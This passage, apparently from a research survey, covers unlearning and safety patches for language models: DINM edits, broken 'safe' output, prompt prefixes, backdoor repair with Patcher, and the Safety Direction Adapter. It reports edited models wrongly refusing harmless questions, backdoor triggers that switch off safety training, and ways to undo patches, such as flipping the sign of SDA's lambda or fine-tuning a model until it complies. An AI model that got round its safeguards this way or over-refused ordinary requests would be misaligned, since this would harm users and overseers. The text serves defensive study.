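Any model that can still learn will acquire the deleted material if trained on it enough, even a model that never knew it. Tests that retrain a model on that material therefore measure how much work the attacker has to do. They can reveal hidden knowledge only if the unlearned model learns faster than one that never saw the material. Deeb and Roger's test avoids this problem.

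Researchers disagree about which of these a deletion should achieve. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) treats a delay in relearning as the measure of success. This makes sense for weapons knowledge, since an attacker may give up if recovery takes enough effort. A delay is also enough to stop a developer from undoing a deletion by accident. But the delay has to hold against the attacker's best method, and small changes in the learning rate have repeatedly shortened it.

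Other researchers want the unlearned model to match one trained without the material. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, point out that such a model wouldn't assign every deleted text the lowest possible probability, because it can partly predict some of them from other things it learned. Methods that push the probability as low as possible may therefore overshoot, and one collapsed model answered a question by repeating the word "keen". *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) applies the same standard to retraining, which should not bring the deleted text back if the new data is harmless.

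Delaying relearning can conflict with matching a model that never learned the information. Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model is harder to teach than a filtered one, which helps with delay but makes the match worse. For personal data, that mismatch could itself be a problem, because unusual behaviour on one person's records may reveal that someone asked for their deletion. Any test of the match must include how fast the model relearns, since Lee and colleagues' bilingual model matched the English-only one in its outputs but still kept its knowledge of Korean.

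### Which of these are still edits?

MCU, FRP, SpecDef and simulated retraining all modify a finished model, so a developer can use them to address problems discovered after training. UNDO also starts from a finished model, but it overwrites every weight and can take most of the compute of a new training run. Distilling into random weights produces a new model. Filtering and suppression during pretraining aren't edits, because the developer has to know what to exclude before training begins.

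Developers who keep control of the weights have an easier option, which is to repeat the deletion after fine-tuning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that neither its own method nor earlier ones withstood fine-tuning attacks. But adding the same weight change again after fine-tuning lowered the model's score on hazardous biology, even when the fine-tuning data had included the deleted material. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers on its own servers could do this each time, but it can't do it for copies that other people fine-tune once the weights are public.

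## Can an edit serve as a lasting safety fix?

A safety patch is an edit or small add-on meant to stop one harmful behaviour, such as explaining how to commit a crime, without retraining the model. It can work quickly, but there is little evidence that it lasts. The main studies score each patch right after applying it. Some models that pass have also stopped producing readable text. Patches are most dependable when the developer also runs the model and can retest it and patch it again.

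### Editing a "toxic" layer

ROME and similar editors attach a new answer to a named subject. A harmful request often has no single subject, and people can word it in many ways, so these editors don't suit safety fixes. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DINM, an editor that works from one example. The example contains a harmful question, an attack prompt (text designed to get past the model's safety training), an unsafe response and a refusal.

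DINM computes the model's hidden states for the two responses and picks the layer where they differ most:

toxic layer = the layer ℓ with the largest ‖h_safe − h_unsafe‖

It then trains only the second MLP matrix of that layer, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits, for a few steps. The training minimises

−c · log P(refusal | request) + KL divergence on an ordinary request

The first term makes the refusal more likely. The second penalises changes to the model's answer to a harmless request, and c sets the balance between them.

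The name "toxic layer" is too specific, because the two responses differ in wording and tone as well as toxicity. Still, the choice of layer matters. When Wang and colleagues edited a random layer of Mistral 7B instead, the average share of safe responses fell from 96.6% to 67.9%.

DINM also adds an instruction to every request. The instruction begins "If the user's request is reasonable, give the correct answer." The table shows the effect of this instruction separately from the effect of the edit. Each figure is the share of safe responses, averaged over the original request and four variations. One variation drops the attack prompt, and the other three change the question, the attack prompt or both.

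| Model | Unmodified (%) | Instruction only (%) | Edit only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 43.7 | 64.8 | 81.7 | 88.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1 | 71.6 | 80.3 | 96.6 |

The instruction matters most when both the question and the attack prompt are new. In these cases, including it raised the share of safe responses from 52.2% to 77.5% for the edited Llama 2 model and from 60.6% to 93.6% for the edited Mistral model. The instruction isn't in the weights, so anyone who runs the model can leave it out.

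The edit also made the models refuse to answer harmless questions, such as which city the International Criminal Court is in. Mistral's score on a general knowledge test fell from 51.2% to 47.5%.

Wang and colleagues describe DINM's changes as permanent. In their analysis, ordinary safety training leaves the toxic weights almost unchanged and steers the hidden states around them, while DINM changes the weights themselves. But by their measure, DINM reduced the toxicity of the edited weights by only 2.72%. They also tested each model immediately after the edit, so "permanent" means that the change is in the weights, and their tests don't show how long it lasts.

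### Broken output that looks safe

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, found that many apparently safe responses from edited models were meaningless, a problem they call pseudo-detoxification. An edited model might answer a question about hacking a cash machine with "Car. Car. Car. Car." A safety classifier labels this as safe because it contains nothing harmful.

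They tested DINM and FT-M, the fine-tuning editor that Yang and colleagues also used, on six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they applied DINM to 50 examples with a learning rate of 0.0005 and ten training steps. Unsafe responses almost disappeared, but Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B produced almost nothing but repetition. Only Qwen2 7B gave safe responses without noticeable repetition.

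They then tried five learning rates and between 1 and 15 steps. Stronger training generally led to fewer unsafe responses but more repetition. For the remaining tests, they counted both unsafe and repetitive responses as failures and used the settings that gave the fewest failures for each model and editor. Their detector flags only extreme repetition, so other kinds of nonsense could pass as safe.

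Broken output may also have inflated DINM's original results. Wang and colleagues measured fluency by the variety of word sequences in a response, so a response that repeats one word scores close to zero. After editing, the average score fell from 6.66 to 5.28 on Llama 2 and from 5.34 to 4.58 on Mistral. If the whole drop came from responses that collapsed completely, about 21% of responses collapsed on Llama 2 and 14% on Mistral. Milder repetition in many responses could have lowered the average just as much, but in either case complete collapse can't explain most of DINM's success.

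### Several behaviours and several languages

A developer usually has more than one behaviour to fix. Dong and colleagues used DINM to edit one model for ten harmful requests, one after another, and tested all ten after every edit. If the edits worked together, failures should have fallen steadily.

| Model | Result as edits accumulated |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Failures fell steadily |
| Qwen2 7B | Results got worse after more than eight edits |
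| Ministral 8B | Unsafe responses increased |
| Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B | Repetition increased sharply |

The ten edits were tested in only one order, and another might have worked better. But a developer fixes problems in the order users report them, so a method that needs a favourable order is of limited use. Ten edits is also very few compared with the thousands of facts some editors can write.

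For the language tests, they translated 100 examples from English into Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese. Even when they edited and tested in the same language, only DINM on Qwen2 7B worked consistently. On other models, DINM did much worse in languages such as Bengali and Hindi, and some edits made the model less safe.

Edits made in English mostly failed to carry over to other languages, again except for DINM on Qwen2 7B. Human raters checked some of the Qwen2 results. By their count, the unedited model gave 90 unsafe responses to the 100 Chinese requests.

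| Editor | Unsafe Chinese responses after editing in English | After editing in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| DINM | 2 | 3 |
| FT-M | 41 | 82 |

FT-M did better in Chinese when the edit was in English, so editing in the user's own language isn't always best. These counts leave out repetitive output, which could account for some of the improvement.

The study did not fine-tune any model after editing it. DINM edits a single layer, and factual edits confined to one layer often disappeared in Wen and Zhang's fine-tuning tests. Safety edits may be fragile for the same reason, but they could also last longer than edits that add invented facts, because the model can already produce refusals.

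### A patch in front of the prompt

Some patches leave the model's weights unchanged. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) train 50 vectors that are placed before every prompt. For Llama 2 7B, this adds about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size. They train the vectors first to make the model copy a safer model's responses, then to make it prefer those responses to its own. A vendor could send customers the vectors as a small file to fix a problem between major releases.

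Before the patch, Llama 2 was given 120 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and it produced some for every one of them within 25 attempts. With the patch, it did so for 43% of the prompts. Arif and colleagues then tried to combine this patch with one against gender bias.

| Patch on Llama 2 7B | Toxic rate (%) | Gender bias score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.66 |
| Toxicity only | 43 | 0.70 |
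| Average of the two patches | 100 | 0.60 |
| New bias patch trained alongside the first | 83 | 0.15 |
| Same patch trained on toxicity, then bias | 58 | 0.03 |

In the last two rows, Arif and colleagues mixed toxicity examples into the bias training, yet some of the protection against toxicity still disappeared. The bias patch alone lowered the toxic rate to zero but made the output much more repetitive, so they don't count that as a real improvement.

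The main experiments keep the model's weights frozen, so they don't test whether the patch still works after a customer fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning can change how the model responds to the 50 vectors, even though it can't change the vectors themselves.

### A patch for backdoors

Some backdoors switch off a model's safety training when the prompt contains their trigger, such as "Current year: 2026". *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to repair such a model after a user reports a single unsafe response. The method measures how strongly each token in the prompt affects the probability of that response. It then clusters the tokens to separate those with a strong influence, which are likely to be the trigger, from the rest.

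Patcher inserts the suspected trigger into 150 other harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them with and without the trigger. Penalties limit changes to the model's other behaviour. The training uses LoRA, so this is closer to a small round of safety training than to an edit of one fact.

Gao and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with five backdoor attacks and four ordinary tasks. Before repair, the attacks succeeded on at least 91% of triggered requests in all 20 combinations of attack and task. After repair with Patcher, they succeeded on at most 5%, and accuracy on the ordinary tasks stayed close to its previous level, so the model had not collapsed. After editing with ROME, the attacks still succeeded on at least 91% of triggered requests. With the learned prefix from Arif and colleagues, they succeeded on at least 90% in 17 of the 20 combinations. Neither ROME nor the prefix was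 designed for backdoors.

These results come from repaired models tested without further fine-tuning. Teaching a model to refuse when the trigger appears may hide the backdoor instead of removing it, in which case later training could bring it back. The developer could run Patcher again, but only after someone noticed and reported another unsafe response.

### A patch that comes last

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, avoid the problem of later training by applying the patch after it. Their method, SDA, is for organisations that download models which other people have fine-tuned. It uses the original safety-trained model to find a direction v, the average difference between its hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts, scaled to length one. It then adds this change to several matrices in the fine-tuned model:

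ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

For any key k, the patched matrix returns

(W + ΔW)k = Wk + λ(vᵀWk)v

This multiplies the part of the output along v by 1 + λ. If v is (1, 0) and λ is 0.2, an output of (0.5, 1) becomes (0.6, 1). An output of (0, 1) stays the same, because the patch can only strengthen a signal that the matrix still produces.

Once Han and Takahashi had found v for a family of models, they could use it for every model fine-tuned from the same original. The table gives average scores for eight models related to Llama 3.2 1B. Higher scores are better. The third row measures how often a model answers harmless requests that it might wrongly refuse.

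| Test | Original safety-trained model | Fine-tuned models | With SDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 |
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| Answering harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

The patch's effects varied widely across the eight models behind these averages. Two models account for about 80% of the total fall in the first row, and one of them is the base model from before safety training. The patch lowered the overall score of three of the eight. On four models based on Qwen3.5 27B, it improved refusal of harmful requests by 5.6 points but lowered the score on harmless requests by 7.6 points.

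The exact gains are also uncertain because the three language models that rated the responses all gave the same rating to only 22.4% of them. In some tests, using a single model's ratings would have changed the measured result from a safety gain to a loss.

In their main experiments, Han and Takahashi don't train a patched model any further. The patch doesn't have to survive further training, because the organisation can detach it beforehand and reattach it afterwards. Each new version of the model still needs testing, since the same patch helps some models and harms others.

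### Repairs written by another language model

In weight-space programming, a language model writes a network's weights directly instead of training it. Researchers at MIT reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write a network that plays the video game Breakout and repair a fault in a small language model. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) reproduced the game result in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. The original network had scored 517, and their three networks scored 514, 550 and 307.

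In the written network, only 815 of the original's 20,486 weights were non-zero. Some were as large as 1,000, so the network's units act like on/off switches. When Goworek and colleagues had two language models translate one of Astra's Breakout networks back into Python, both resulting programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. On handwritten digits, which no short program can recognise well, Astra's networks averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a trained network.

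The claim about repairing language models is weaker. The MIT researchers reported a gain in mathematics for a Qwen model. But according to a critique that Goworek and colleagues cite, the repair stopped the model from repeating itself and did not improve its mathematics. The gain also shrank sharply under different settings for sampling words. Stopping repetition is still useful, but it is much simpler than teaching a model to recognise harmful requests.

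*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested such repairs more broadly. Its score runs from 0 to 1, rewarding improvement and penalizing damage to other abilities, large edits and heavy computation. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.404 on 13 repair tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.571 on the nine it attempted. These are minimum scores, because runs flagged for possible rule-breaking count as zero. When repairing language models, no system came close to a fix found by ordinary gradient training. The score doesn't measure whether a repair lasts.

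Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, tested the effect of later training, though on game-playing networks rather than repaired language models. Several language models wrote weights for a network with 57,289 parameters. Lehmann then trained 18 of the resulting networks further with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A single PPO update removed most of their success. The table gives noise levels relative to the typical size of the weights in each matrix.

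| Change to the written network | Games solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 51 |
| Random noise of one part in 10 million | 31 |
| Random noise of one part in 10,000 | 5 |
| PPO, at the first saved checkpoint | 4 |
| Random change of the same size as PPO's | 6 |

The random change did as much damage as PPO, so the network failed because the change to its weights was too large, not because it had learned a conflicting lesson. Much of the damage at the lowest noise level came from weights that should have been exactly zero. One part of the network also runs 128 times per move, which could magnify small errors. An error that grew by 10% with each run would end up about 200,000 times larger.

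When Lehmann asked for robust weights, two of the language models wrote networks that could withstand about 10,000 times more noise. But PPO's first update was still 10 to 100 times larger than the noise these networks could withstand, and they lost most of their success. A repair to a trained language model might hold up better, because the surrounding weights already tolerate small changes, but a developer would have to test this before relying on it.

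A useful patch can carry an unrequested behaviour that its benchmark does not reveal, no matter who or what wrote the patch. Inspecting the weights is only a partial check. In Goworek and colleagues' tests, Astra picked out a malicious add-on in 23 of 32 cases but never identified its trigger or described what it did.

### One hundred fixes

A high average survival rate can give false confidence when every fix matters. Suppose a developer makes 100 safety fixes and each has a 95% chance of surviving the next round of fine-tuning. On average, 95 survive. If they survive or fail independently, the chance that all of them survive is

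0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

For a 95% chance that all 100 survive, each would need a survival probability of about 99.95%.

Real fixes probably don't fail independently, especially if they share a layer. If they always survived or failed together, the chance that all survive would be 95%. If they only tended to fail together, it would be between 0.6% and 95%. A joint failure is easier to notice, because testing any one fix reveals it, but it does much more damage.

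The average also gives every fix equal weight, though losing one that blocks instructions for a weapon could matter far more than losing five corrections to film release dates. An attacker can keep trying requests until one works, so the developer should test each important fix separately and with several wordings.

### Hosted models and released weights

A company that hosts a model controls it, so the company can retest and repeat safety fixes after each round of training, as it can with deletions. It can also return to an earlier version if a patch causes harm. If the patch is an added instruction or prefix, the company can keep it in place because users can't remove it. Users can still look for prompts that get around the patch.

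Once a developer releases the weights, it loses this control. A user can drop the instruction that DINM relies on, leave out a learned prefix, detach an adapter or fine-tune the model until it complies. The evidence on factual edits and deletions also suggests that determined users can undo changes to the weights themselves. The developer can publish a patch for a problem it finds later, but it can't make users apply the patch to copies they have already downloaded.

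Publishing a patch can help an attacker. With SDA, changing the sign of λ makes the patch weaken the signal it was meant to strengthen. Han and Takahashi therefore recommend controlling access to patch files, although anyone with the original safety-trained model can compute a similar direction.

### Quick stopgap or standing fix?

The main argument for patches is speed. Arif and colleagues point out that vendors often release major new versions only once or twice a year, so a known problem could otherwise remain for months. Their prefix took 1.7 hours to train. Finding an SDA direction for a model with 1 to 2 billion parameters took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor, and the organisation can remove the patch if it causes trouble. Full safety training doesn't guarantee lasting protection either. Han and Takahashi found that several fine-tuned models had lost some of the original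 model's safety, although on average those based on Qwen3 1.7B had not.

The case against relying on patches is that developers know too little about how patches fail. The same edit can work on one model and badly damage another, and adding another edit or testing in a different language can reveal failures that the first test missed. A patch that appears to work may also make retraining seem less urgent. Developers can guard against this by giving each patch an expiry date and keeping the requests that exposed the problem as a permanent test. They can remove the patch once a retrained model passes that test without it.
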